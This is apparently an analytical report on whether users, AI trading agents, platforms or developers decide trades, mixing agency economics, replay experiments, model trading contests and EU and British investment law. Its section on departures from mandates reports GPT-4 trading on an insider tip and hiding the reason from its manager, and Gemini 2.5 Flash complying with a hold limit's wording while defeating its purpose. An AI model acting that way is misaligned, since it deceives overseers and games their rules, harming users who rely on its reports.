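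A user may want growth, safety and ready cash, and the difficulty lies in weighing these conflicting goals. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem among annotators, the people or programs that help train a model by marking which of two answers is better. Annotators have discretion when the principles they apply conflict or don't settle the choice, and Buyl and colleagues found that they often used it arbitrarily. Three widely used models of the time also ranked the principles quite differently from the human annotators. The study concerned the safety of answers, not investments, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model will weigh growth against safety as its user would.

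An agent that tries to infer the weights from the user's past trades may also need principles to establish which similarities between trades matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein came to accept Dworkin's view that reasoning from similar cases needs such principles. For example, if the user once put a $200 bonus into a risky share, the agent can't tell from that trade alone whether the user likes risk or only likes risking small sums.

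The kind of discretion the agent had affects what the user can complain about afterwards. If it was weak, the user can say that the agent misapplied the instruction, but if it was strong, the user can say only that the agent chose carelessly. Under the content test, the agent picked the token in both cases, just as the sergeant picked the men. An instruction to buy the largest listed American company by market value also supplies a standard, but the agent can look up the answer, so the user has decided what to buy.

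### When the user approves but the agent chooses

Under per-trade approval, the user confirms the asset, direction and amount of every trade but may still not be the one who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board may have the right to reject any project and still approve whatever the executives bring to it.

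The model has a principal and a subordinate, who stand here for the user and the agent. They have at least three possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that neither party would pick a project at random, and doing nothing gives both zero. The principal learns the payoffs of every project with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and each increase takes more effort than the last. The principal's favourite project would give the principal B. The subordinate's favourite would give the principal αB on average, where α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how closely their interests agree.

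Suppose the principal keeps the right to decide. An informed principal picks the project that earns B. An uninformed principal accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a different pick could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

U = E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − C(E)

where C(E) is the principal's cost of learning. The middle term contains the probability that the subordinate's choice prevails, (1 − E)e.

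Suppose the user knows enough to judge one trade in ten, so E = 0.1, and the agent is informed nine times in ten, so e = 0.9. The results are:

- The user's own choice prevails with probability 0.10.
- The agent's choice prevails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- No trade takes place with probability 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

If the user gave up the right to approve, the agent's choice would prevail whenever the agent was informed, which happens with probability 0.90. At these values of E and e, keeping the right of approval lowers the agent's share only from 0.90 to 0.81. For a user who approves everything unread, E is zero and approval makes no difference.

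An uninformed user accepts proposals whenever α is above zero, so a long run of approvals does not show that the trades were good for the user. The user also has less reason to check a better-informed agent. In the model, becoming informed is worth (1 − αe)B to the user before costs. If B is $1,000 and α is 0.6, that value falls from $700 when e is 0.5 to $460 when e is 0.9.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. It assumes that an uninformed subordinate admits to knowing nothing, but AI agents often invent missing details. If the agent proposes a trade anyway and the user accepts it, the 0.09 chance of no trade is added to the chance that the agent chooses the trade. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's preferred option never loses the principal money, but tokens can. They note in a footnote that if some proposals would lose money, an uninformed principal can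 withhold approval until the subordinate proves that its proposal would not. This works only for facts the principal can verify. An agent can prove that a token has traded for three years, but not that its price will rise.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate also has private interests and works less hard when the principal is likely to overrule it. This loss of effort is one of their main reasons for delegating, but it hardly applies to software that runs the same search either way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) doubts that most current agents have hidden goals contrary to their users' instructions, though it expects this to change when agents serve several parties at once. The figure of 0.81 is unaffected because it depends on who has the information, not on motives. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in companies. It argues that a system that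 proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off.

### Four hard cases

The tests give different results for the 3 a.m. token and for some simpler arrangements. The simpler arrangements show where the content test needs to be revised.

| Case | Consent test | Content test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token bought under an open goal | User | Agent | User, platform and developer |
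| Fixed rule too complex for the user to foresee | User | User | User, if foreseeing the type of trade is enough |
| Coin toss the user ordered | User | User, after a repair | User |
| Strategy copied from a stranger | User | Stranger | Mainly the user |
| Agent that asks and always hears yes | User | Usually the agent | User, who could have refused |

Suppose a user tells an agent to follow a rule that scores 500 stocks on 30 measures every hour and buys $100 of the highest scorer. The user could not do the calculations and does not foresee any of the purchases. But anyone with the rule and the data would pick the same stock, so the user decided each purchase by adopting the rule and left the agent nothing to decide. If the user had instead told the agent to invent a rule and follow it, the agent would have made the investment decision when it wrote the rule.

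Suppose the user tells the agent to toss a coin and buy $500 of Ford on heads or $500 of General Motors on tails. Read literally, the content test makes this the coin's decision. A sensible fix is to attribute the decision to whoever set the options and the odds. The user set both and decided that either share would do, so the decision is still the user's even though chance picked the share. A language model's output usually involves a random draw too, but its options and odds come from its training and from whatever it has just read.

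Copying trades raises another problem. If the user tells the agent to repeat every trade made from a stranger's public wallet, the stranger picks the tokens, perhaps without knowing that the user exists. The content test correctly identifies the stranger as the picker. But the stranger was investing their own money, and it would be odd to call that managing the user's money. Picking tokens counts as managing someone's money only if the picker is choosing for that person.

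If a user has approved all 100 of an agent's proposed trades, that record alone doesn't show whether the user chose them. One check is whether the user would have approved a different proposal just as readily. If the user would have tapped "yes" to any of 50 tokens, the tap did not determine which token to buy. But the user made a real choice if they knew the token and would have refused the other 49, even if the agent suggested it.

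### "It's only a tool"

Some people reject the content test because they think software makes no decisions. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the Quoine case before the appeal, came close to this view. The judge called the trading programs "mere machines" and compared them to a kitchen blender. If the agent is only a machine, it did not decide to buy the token, and the user seems to be the only one left who could have.

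That last step doesn't follow, because even a tool's output can contain a choice that somebody supplied, and that person need not be the user. After calling the programs machines, the judge still had to find the person whose knowledge and intentions lay behind them. For a blender, this is the cook who puts in the ingredients and presses the button, but for trading software the judge held that it is the programmer, and expressly not the person who turns the software on.

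In the Quoine case, the supplier was easy to identify because Mr Boonen had put the price of 10 bitcoin in the code, but no one put the token's name in the agent's code. The judge limited the ruling to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and left open the case of artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own". Trading agents built on language models are not reliably deterministic. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, leading models made "wildly different decisions" from the same instructions.

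Parts of such a choice can still be traced to their sources. The developer's training may have supplied the attitude to risk, the platform the menu of assets, and a web page the name of the token. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent without ambitions of its own is a "perfect instrument" for whoever controls its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on, and so is not neutral. A user who had chosen the risk score, the data and a short list of tokens would control most of these, and the tool objection would be largely right about that user. The user in the wallet example controls few of them. Calling the purchase "the agent's decision" is shorthand for saying that the choice came from the software and the people behind it, which requires no view about whether software has a mind.

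### Consenting to a risk

The consent test is also open to objection, because Premise 1 of the consent argument treats accepting a risk as the same as choosing what happens. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts the risk of infection but does not choose to be infected. Similarly, a user who accepts that an agent may lose money has not chosen the trade that loses it.

Defenders of the test can point to people who appoint human managers. These clients give general permission to trade, often without knowing which shares the manager will buy. They still own the shares, and they can't disown a purchase because the price fell. If that permission can cover a thousand trades by a human manager, there seems to be no reason it can't cover as many by software.

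This reply shows that a general permission can make a trade binding. But clients say that the manager picked the shares, pay for the picking and dismiss managers who pick badly. None of this would make sense if the clients had picked the shares themselves. So premise 1 is true if "adopt" means that the client accepts the trade as binding, but false if it means that the client chose it.

### Licensing, compensation and blame

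A licensing authority needs to know who will be choosing investments for other people, so it can check their competence and honesty beforehand. The content test suits this purpose if it is limited to people choosing for a client, which excludes the stranger with the public wallet. The consent test would defeat the purpose, because every client of a portfolio manager consents, so no manager would need a licence. The control test would cover too many firms, including any exchange able to refuse an order.

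Deciding compensation takes two steps. The first is to decide whether the purchase stands against the person who sold the token. Consent is the better test here, because the seller cannot know what a buyer told an agent and has to be able to rely on the trade. The law of authority sets the exact limits. If the purchase stands, the user initially bears the $1,000 loss. The second step is to decide whether someone else should repay it. The control test is more useful for this, because it focuses on the party that could have prevented the loss and gives that party a reason to do so next time. The content test still matters if a firm had undertaken to choose well.

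If the content test were used to assign blame, it would reward vagueness, since the less a user specified, the less the user would have decided. People do seem to take advantage of vagueness. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people delegated tasks to machines and could profit from cheating. Over 80% cheated when they could give the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to write rules. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, a preprint of the same research, reports that people requested cheating more often when they could get it without telling the machine what to do.

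The control test prevents this escape if foreseeing the type of act is enough, as it was for the Singapore Court of Appeal. A user who demands profit at any cost, and can see that the agent may manipulate prices to get it, deserves blame even without naming a trade. So does a user who learns in the evening that the agent has started manipulating prices and leaves it running overnight. The user who woke up to a fallen token did neither, and was at most careless with $2,000.

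## Measuring how much of the result comes from the agent

An investigator can read an instruction closely to list the choices it seems to leave open, then check that list with a replay. In a replay, the investigator gives an agent the same instruction, market data and money as before, changes one other thing, and compares the trades. If the trades differ widely, the instruction did not determine them.

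To replay the 3 a.m. purchase, the investigator would restore the account to its state just before the trade, with $10,000 in cash, and give the agent the same eight-word instruction and any earlier conversation it had access to. The agent's tools should return the same prices and web pages as they did that night. The investigator would then change one element at a time and compare each result with the original replay.

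| What the investigator changes | What a different trade points to |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain repeat) | Chance in the model's output |
| The model | The model's training and habits |
| The wording, with the same meaning | The model's sensitivity to phrasing |
| The wording, with a new limit or preference | The user's power to settle that choice |
| The assets the platform displays | The platform's influence |

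The replay must use only information that was available at the time of the trade. If the model was released later, its training data may include what happened to the token. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Seeing information even a few hours early can also change the result. In Wang's test, a simple rule that trades on company news gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost about 0.07% when each headline became visible only after its minute of publication.

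### A worked example

Suppose two models each manage the wallet for a month under two wordings, "seize the best opportunities" and "find the best opportunities and act on them". The returns are:

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Model B | −8% | −6% | −7% |
| Average | −2% | 0% | −1% |

A standard way to divide up the variation is to square each result's distance from the overall average of −1 and add the squares:

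- Total: 5² + 7² + (−7)² + (−5)² = 148
- Model: each model's average is 6 points from −1 and covers two results, so 4 × 6² = 144
- Wording: each wording's average is 1 point from −1 and covers two results, so 4 × 1² = 4

The model accounts for 144 of 148, or 97%, and the wording for the other 3%. It is better to count that 3% as the model's reaction to phrasing than as the user's contribution. The two wordings mean the same thing, so a user who typed the second was not choosing a return 2 points higher.

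The 97% also depends on which instructions the investigator compares. If the second wording were "keep everything in cash", both models would return 0% under it. The total would then be 76, with 36 due to the model and 4 to the wording. The remaining 36 is an interaction, meaning the effect of changing the model depends on the wording. The models' returns differ by 12 points under the open goal and are the same under the cash instruction. An investigator should therefore report the gap between models separately for each instruction, because a single percentage doesn't show which instructions left the agent room to choose.

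Each combination in the example ran only once, so the table can't show how much of the 12-point gap would remain if the runs were repeated. Wang's results suggest that repeating a run can change the result considerably. Wang tested six models over three periods of the American stock market, in 91 runs. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. In the runs that hid company names, the seed also changed the aliases, which may account for some of the 5.2 points. But when Wang reran models with the same seed, the results still differed by 5.4 points on average, though the code had changed slightly between runs.

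### Comparing trades instead of returns

Returns are a poor guide to whether the user or the agent made a decision. Two agents can buy different tokens and both gain 3%, or buy the same token an hour apart and get different returns. Much of a return also comes from the market. In Wang's median run, exposure to the market and to broad investing styles, such as growth shares, accounted for 78% of the return, and Wang found no statistically significant skill beyond that in any run. How much to hold in shares is also a choice, but an investigator can see it directly in the positions.

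It is better to compare the assets, directions and sizes of the trades in each run. A simple measure divides the number of assets two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run spends $2,000 on token X and another spends $1,000 on X and $3,000 on Y, they share one of two assets, an overlap of 0.5. To account for size, the investigator divides the dollars the runs have in common ($1,000 of X) by the sum of the larger holding in each asset ($2,000 of X plus $3,000 of Y), which gives 0.2. Opposite bets on the same asset should count as no overlap.

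The investigator also has to decide how finely to describe a trade. Suppose the agent buys the 3 a.m. token in only 3 of 20 replays but buys some small, volatile token in 19 of them. The choice of that particular token was then largely chance, but buying such tokens was a stable habit of the agent, which its developer could have discovered by testing. Twenty replays is also a small sample, since an agent that buys a given token 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not buying it in any of them.

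### Contests between models

Several organisers have run contests in which leading models trade on the same instruction. These contests are loose replays, because the models' accounts diverge after the first trade and later decisions start from different positions.

The best-known example is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and the sole goal of maximising profit. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes, but no news. The models could trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet with borrowed money on a price rising or falling. The table combines the final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six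 AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with the habits Nof1 observed in trial runs and early in the season.

| Model | Final balance | Return | Habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Wide limits for taking profits and losses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely bet on falling prices |
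| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Traded most often |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Usually traded least often |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Lowest stated confidence |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* put GPT-5's loss higher, at more than 62%.

One trade that Nof1 published shows how much the instruction left to the model. With an account worth about $10,259, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a position of roughly $67,000. The model chose the coin, direction, quantity, leverage and exit prices. It kept to that plan through 443 more evaluations over nearly 16 hours, until the price reached the model's target.

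The ranking of the models is much less informative. Partway through the season, Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same assets with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the leading model had by then. Ross also suspects that the differences in style reflect only each model's bias towards certain words. That hardly matters for the question of who chose the trade, because the user didn't supply the bias.

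A second round put eight models through four contests on American technology shares, with $10,000 per model in each contest. Over two weeks they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). In the contest where models could see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini readily bet on falling ones, and Qwen readily used high leverage. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web and take several steps before trading. The company's business is a system for building trading agents, so it benefits from the attention, although the losses it published do little to promote that system.

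Researchers at the University of Hong Kong have since run ten models in live foreign exchange markets under identical conditions. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the strongest returns, GPT and GLM were near break-even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had lost substantial amounts (Jiang, Li and colleagues, *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*). The models again differed in how often they traded, how much risk they took and how they managed positions. DeepSeek had been one of only two models to make money in Alpha Arena's first season, which is another reason not to read much into a single ranking.

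A single contest isn't enough to distinguish a model's habits from chance, because each model trades through the period only once. Nof1 saw rankings change between runs, but many of the same habits recurred, including Qwen's large positions. A ninefold difference in the number of trades is hard to attribute to the prompt's wording, because both models received the same prompt.

### Repeating the same decision

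In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), Barton, Constantakis and colleagues come closest to a proper replay of real trading decisions. They work for DX Research Group, which built the two trading platforms they studied. They gave three models recorded situations from one platform, repeating each situation three times. In 280 of these cases, they removed the option of doing nothing. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or direction of its trade in 35% of the cases, and two versions of Qwen3.7 did so in about 90% to 95%.

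Barton and colleagues measured how far the models' choices fell short of the best available one, and the three averages were within about 0.01 percentage points of each other. An investigator who compared only these results would have concluded that it made no difference which model ran, or how often. But the users' strategies left the agent discretion. Barton and colleagues point out that the strategies were qualitative, so several trades could satisfy the same one and a changed choice was not necessarily a mistake.

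Consistency varies widely in other tests. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Small models repeated themselves almost perfectly but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. Leading models repeated themselves 50% to 96% of the time.

Some of this variation depends on how the agent is built. Developers can lower a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its output. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaForgeBench* that even at a temperature of zero, models trading directly produced different sequences of trades on identical data. But in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), researchers ran a model on their own machines, set up so that other requests could not affect its replies, and identical prompts produced identical replies in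 over 99.8% of calls. An agent built that way might buy the same token in every replay. That would rule out chance, but the user would have had no more part in choosing the token than before. To find out whether the instruction determined the choice, the investigator would have to repeat the test with a different model.

### Preferences the models bring

Models also favour some investments without a user telling them to. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) collected 567,000 recommendation samples covering shares, funds, cryptocurrencies and savings. The models tested consistently recommended certain products, including Apple and Microsoft shares. The bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and weaker in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen-Plus, all of which are now old models.

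*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for preferences between sectors, company sizes and investment styles. Four of the six showed statistically significant preferences between sectors. The models tended to favour large companies, and most preferred betting against recent price trends over following them. Later work reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) found that a model's choice between two investments can also depend on which one the prompt lists first.

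Wang tested newer models with a prompt that gave them no trading style. All five that traded actively (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5) were more likely to buy shares with positive news. The news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns. None of the studies that name their model versions includes a GPT-6 model or a successor to Claude Fable 5, so the specific preferences may have changed.

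Shared habits make agreement between replays harder to interpret than disagreement. If five models all buy the share with the best headlines, the instruction may have led them to it, or they may share a tendency to buy such shares. One way to tell is to vary the instruction and see whether the purchase stays the same. Barton and colleagues' other platform came close to running this test in public. In February and March 2026, users put real money into 3,505 vaults, all traded by the same model, Qwen3-235B, in a market of 12 tokens. Each user chose settings and could write a strategy. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. Over three weeks, the average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47. So many users are unlikely to have separately asked for that token. The shared model, the shared market data and the platform's design are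 more plausible causes, though the record doesn't separate their effects.

### What the user's words can settle

Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring how the agent's share of the result grows as the instruction gets vaguer. They asked six models to code trading strategies, then tested the code on five years of prices for two cryptocurrencies and five American stocks. Some requests stated every rule, some left out figures such as thresholds, and some gave only a goal. They compared the strategies' Sharpe ratios, which measure return above cash per unit of volatility.

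| What the request gave the model | Gap between best and worst model's Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Every rule | 0.029 |
| The outline of a strategy, without some figures | 0.238 |
| Only a goal | 0.405 |

The gap between the models' results was 14 times as wide when they were given only a goal as when they were given complete rules. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro's strategies had the highest returns and the deepest losses along the way, while DeepSeek's and GPT-5.2's were more cautious. The results were simulated, and a Sharpe ratio partly reflects luck in the period chosen. But the code traded without further judgment from the models, so the differences came from the strategies they had written.

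An instruction can also settle one choice and leave another to the agent. Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt that asked for at least 30% cash when markets looked uncertain or risky. The rule cut the share of money in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, but it did not improve the model's choice of stocks. Barton and colleagues similarly found that when users named a level of leverage in their strategy, the agent's leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. When the agent follows a figure the user stated, the size of the bet is largely the user's choice, even if the agent chose the asset.

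Small changes that no user would regard as a choice can also affect trades. Nof1 found that several models misread the market when the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order. Using "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing also made models behave inconsistently. A model's willingness to borrow seems to depend partly on who wrote the prompt. Nof1's prompt required models to state the leverage for each trade, and Claude chose 20x leverage. Wang gave three models accounts that let them hold positions worth twice their money, and none of them borrowed.

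The platform's display also affects which assets agents choose. On the second of Barton and colleagues' platforms, where most accounts used simulated money, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most heavily traded. Listed assets made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if they had picked at random from what was available. Agents chose the asset ranked third among the risers 1.75 times as often as the one ranked fourth, which they were not shown. Barton and colleagues attribute the difference to the display, since assets on either side of the cutoff were otherwise alike. Part of what looks like the model's decision may therefore come from whoever designed the screen, and a replay that always shows the same list will not measure that part.

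### Choosing within a mandate and departing from it

All these differences can arise while the agent stays within its mandate. An agent that buys token Y when another would have bought token X has used its discretion, and neither has disobeyed. An agent that spends $800 on a trade when its limit is $500 has departed from its mandate, even if it makes the same trade every time. An investigator should therefore count departures from the mandate separately from variation.

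The best-known test of departure is a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. They had GPT-4 act as a trader for an investment firm, put it under pressure to improve its results, and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip anyway and hid the real reason when it reported to its manager. The firm allowed the model to trade shares, so the departure was using the tip and hiding it.

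GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later trading agents have also departed from their instructions, both in the goal-drift simulations described earlier and elsewhere. In one trial, Nof1 temporarily barred an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. It then filed a new trading plan with a bland explanation and went back to holding, which complied with the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Barton and colleagues describe an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. That may have been a memory fault rather than an attempt to evade the user's decision, but the user had still withdrawn the agent's authority to use the strategy.

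Departures are easy to identify only when the mandate has clear limits. On one of Barton and colleagues' platforms, users could set how often an agent should trade and also write a strategy. When the written strategy required more trading than the setting allowed, agents often followed the strategy. Whether they exceeded the mandate depends on whether the user was entitled to rely on the setting or the strategy, and replaying the trades can't show that. The wallet instruction has no setting or limit, so replaying it would show a lot of variation but very few departures, apart from trades that break the law.

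### What a replay cannot show

A replay shows how an agent tends to behave in a given situation, but not why one particular run bought the token. The agent's own explanation may be unreliable, as the insider-trading simulation showed. A replay also can't show how the market would have responded to a different trade. This matters when a token is thinly traded, because a $2,000 order might move its price.

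It also leaves out what the user knew when choosing the model. Suppose a user had read that Qwen takes large positions and picked it for that reason. Changing the model in a replay would then change something the user had chosen, and some of the risk that the worked example attributes to the model would belong to the user. A user who accepted whichever model the app offered made no such choice, but the replays for the two users would look identical.

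Replays are close to direct evidence for the content test, which asks who decided what was bought, but they are much weaker evidence about who should bear the loss. The model accounts for 97% of the variation in returns, but this does not mean its developer owes 97% of the $1,000. If the user understood the danger and wanted the gamble, it may be fair for the user to bear the whole loss, even though every replay bought something different. A firm that had promised to keep the wallet in low-risk assets may owe compensation even if every model in the replay bought the same token.

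## Classifying the arrangement under European Union and British law

Regulators in the European Union and Britain license firms by the services they provide, and one of the main distinctions between services is who makes the investment decisions. A replay may show that the agent picked the 3 a.m. token, but a regulator must still work out which service that was and which firm, if any, provided it.

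### Four investment services

The EU's main law on investment services is MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. It defines portfolio management as managing portfolios under mandates from clients, "on a discretionary client-by-client basis", where the portfolio includes at least one financial instrument, such as a share, bond or derivative. The directive no longer applies in Britain, but British law has kept a very similar definition. *PERG 13 Guidance on investment services and activities and investment firms* sets out how the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), interprets this definition, although the courts make the final decision on its meaning. The corresponding regulated activity in Britain is managing another person's assets in circumstances that involve discretion.

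These rules are aimed at businesses. To decide whether someone provides investment services on a "professional basis", the FCA considers whether the activity has a commercial element and how large it is. A person who picks a share for a neighbour as a favour is unlikely to need a licence.

Three other services lie close to portfolio management:

| Service | What the firm does | Who decides on the trade |
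|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | Recommends a particular trade to a particular client | Client |
| Receiving and transmitting orders | Takes the client's order and passes it to another firm | Client |
| Execution | Concludes the purchase or sale for the client | Client |
| Portfolio management | Chooses trades under the client's mandate | Firm |

One firm can provide several of these services to the same client. To count as investment advice, a recommendation must name a particular investment, and the firm must either present it as suitable for the client or base it on the client's circumstances. "Buy XYZ shares" can qualify, but "buy shares rather than bonds" is too general. Supplying only information can still be implied advice if the firm selects the information to suit what the client wants. An adviser can keep a client's whole portfolio under review without managing it, as long as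 the client makes the decisions.

### The copy-trading rulings

Regulators have already classified copy trading, a service in which software buys investments that the client did not pick. The client chooses which investor to copy and how much money to commit, and the client's account then automatically repeats that investor's trades.

In June 2012, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, answered a question about a firm whose clients chose one or more outside traders. The firm turned those traders' signals into orders without further action from the client. ESMA concluded that the firm needed authorisation for portfolio management. If the client had to act before each transaction, the firm would be providing a different service.

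The FCA's *Copy trading* endorses the 2012 answer and adds that the classification does not change when clients set the sum they want to invest or the amount they are prepared to lose. But the FCA considers the decisions to be the client's if the client specifies the trades precisely enough, as with an instruction to buy or sell instrument A when its price on market B reaches level C.

In the FCA's view, the copy-trading firm exercises discretion by executing the signals automatically. This is a slightly odd use of "discretion", since the firm's staff may have no opinion about any of the trades. It makes sense if the regulator's main concern is that the client has not decided on the trade and that some authorised firm should be responsible for the choice. The copied trader is poorly suited to that role because they are a stranger who may know nothing about the client.

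Some firms let clients intervene without requiring them to. Under ESMA's *On supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023), such a service is still portfolio management if the client has a limited time to approve, change or cancel a trade and the trade goes ahead when the time runs out. It is probably also portfolio management if trades are automatic but the client can set limits on borrowing, close positions or tell the firm to sell at a certain loss. ESMA compares approving a batch of trades in advance to writing a blank cheque, and doesn't count it as approving each trade.

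The 2023 briefing does not bind national regulators. It was also published after Britain left the EU, but the FCA accepts that European guidance can help interpret similarly worded British rules where the FCA has issued none of its own.

These rulings concerned financial instruments, which most crypto tokens are not. The EU regulates other crypto-assets under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has its own category of portfolio management. In April 2025, ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) extended the 2012 answer and the classification part of the 2023 briefing to copy trading in crypto-assets. ESMA reasoned that MiCA and the law on financial instruments define portfolio management in similar terms and that regulators should interpret them consistently. In the EU, a trade in the 3 a.m. token can therefore raise the same question as a trade in a share.

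In Britain, the FCA's guidance defines a managed portfolio as one that includes a financial instrument, though a single one may be enough. A wallet with one share and nineteen tokens could therefore count, but a wallet that holds only tokens would not, unless one of the tokens was itself a financial instrument.

### A procedure for classifying an instruction

Together, the rulings give a reviewer four steps to follow:

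1. Check that the portfolio includes a financial instrument or, in the EU, a crypto-asset.
2. Identify a firm that is acting for the client as a business.
3. Ask whether the client must act before each trade. If so, the service is not portfolio management, but it may be advice, transmission or execution.
4. If the client need not act, ask whether the client has fixed the exact trigger and the exact trade. If so, the decision is the client's. If not, the service is portfolio management, whatever limits the client has put on the amount or the loss.

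The next table applies steps 3 and 4 to versions of the instructions compared earlier, assuming that a firm runs the agent for the user and the assets are covered.

| Instruction | Must the user act before each trade? | Has the user fixed the trigger and the trade? | Likely service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $100 of ROAR whenever it closes 2% below the previous close | No | Yes | Transmission or execution |
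| Rebalance to 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI on the first Monday of each month | No | Yes | Transmission or execution |
| Keep the portfolio near 20% ROAR and 80% HMNI | No | Only in part | Uncertain |
| "Seize the best opportunities" | No | No | Portfolio management |
| The same, but stop after losing $1,000 | No | No | Portfolio management |
| The same, with ten minutes to object to each trade | No | No | Portfolio management |
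| The same, with per-trade approval | Yes | No | Probably advice, with transmission or execution |

The rebalancing target without a date is the hardest to classify. The user has chosen both shares and their weights, which is most of the investment decision, but the agent chooses when to trade. Suppose the wallet starts with $2,000 of ROAR and $8,000 of HMNI, and ROAR doubles while HMNI stays the same. An agent that rebalances then sells $1,600 of ROAR to bring it back to 20% of $12,000. If ROAR then falls to its old price, the wallet is worth $10,800. An agent that waited until after the fall would have nothing to rebalance, and the wallet would be worth $10,000. The $800 difference comes from the agent's timing, since the user's instruction is the same in both cases.

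The FCA's example of a client-determined trade includes a precise trigger, which this instruction lacks. But choosing between Monday and Thursday seems too minor a decision to make a firm a portfolio manager. A firm can avoid this uncertainty by asking the user for a date, or for a band such as "whenever ROAR moves more than 5 points from its target".

Requiring the user to approve each trade changes how an open goal is classified, even if the user approves everything unread, because the regulators' test depends on whether the trade needs the client's action. This is much easier to apply than a test of how much thought the client gives the trade, because a firm can prove that a client tapped "yes" but not that the client understood the token. The user still has some protection, because a firm that recommends trades based on the user's circumstances is giving investment advice and has to check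 that the trades are suitable.

### Which firm would be the manager?

The case for classifying trading as portfolio management is stronger for an AI agent than for copy trading. A copied trader's followers all get the same trades, while the agent works in one user's account, from that user's instruction, and may read the user's other holdings before it chooses. This is closer to the "client-by-client" management in the definition.

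The analogy is weaker on who the manager is. The copy-trading rulings all assume a firm that serves the client. Suppose the owner of the $10,000 wallet lives in Lyon or Leeds, uses it to hold shares, and connects a general-purpose model to an execution-only broker, which carries out orders without giving advice. The agent can't be the firm. The Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform in England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI could change consumer finance. The possible managers are the platform and the developer, but there may be no manager.

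The argument for treating the platform as the manager draws on copy trading. A copy-trading firm counts as the manager even though it picks no trades, because it carries out someone else's picks under a standing permission from the client. Clicking an "autocopy" button can be enough, since ESMA treats the click as the client's mandate. A user who logs in to a broker and authorises an agent to trade has arguably given a similar permission. The broker also chooses which assets and tools the agent can use.

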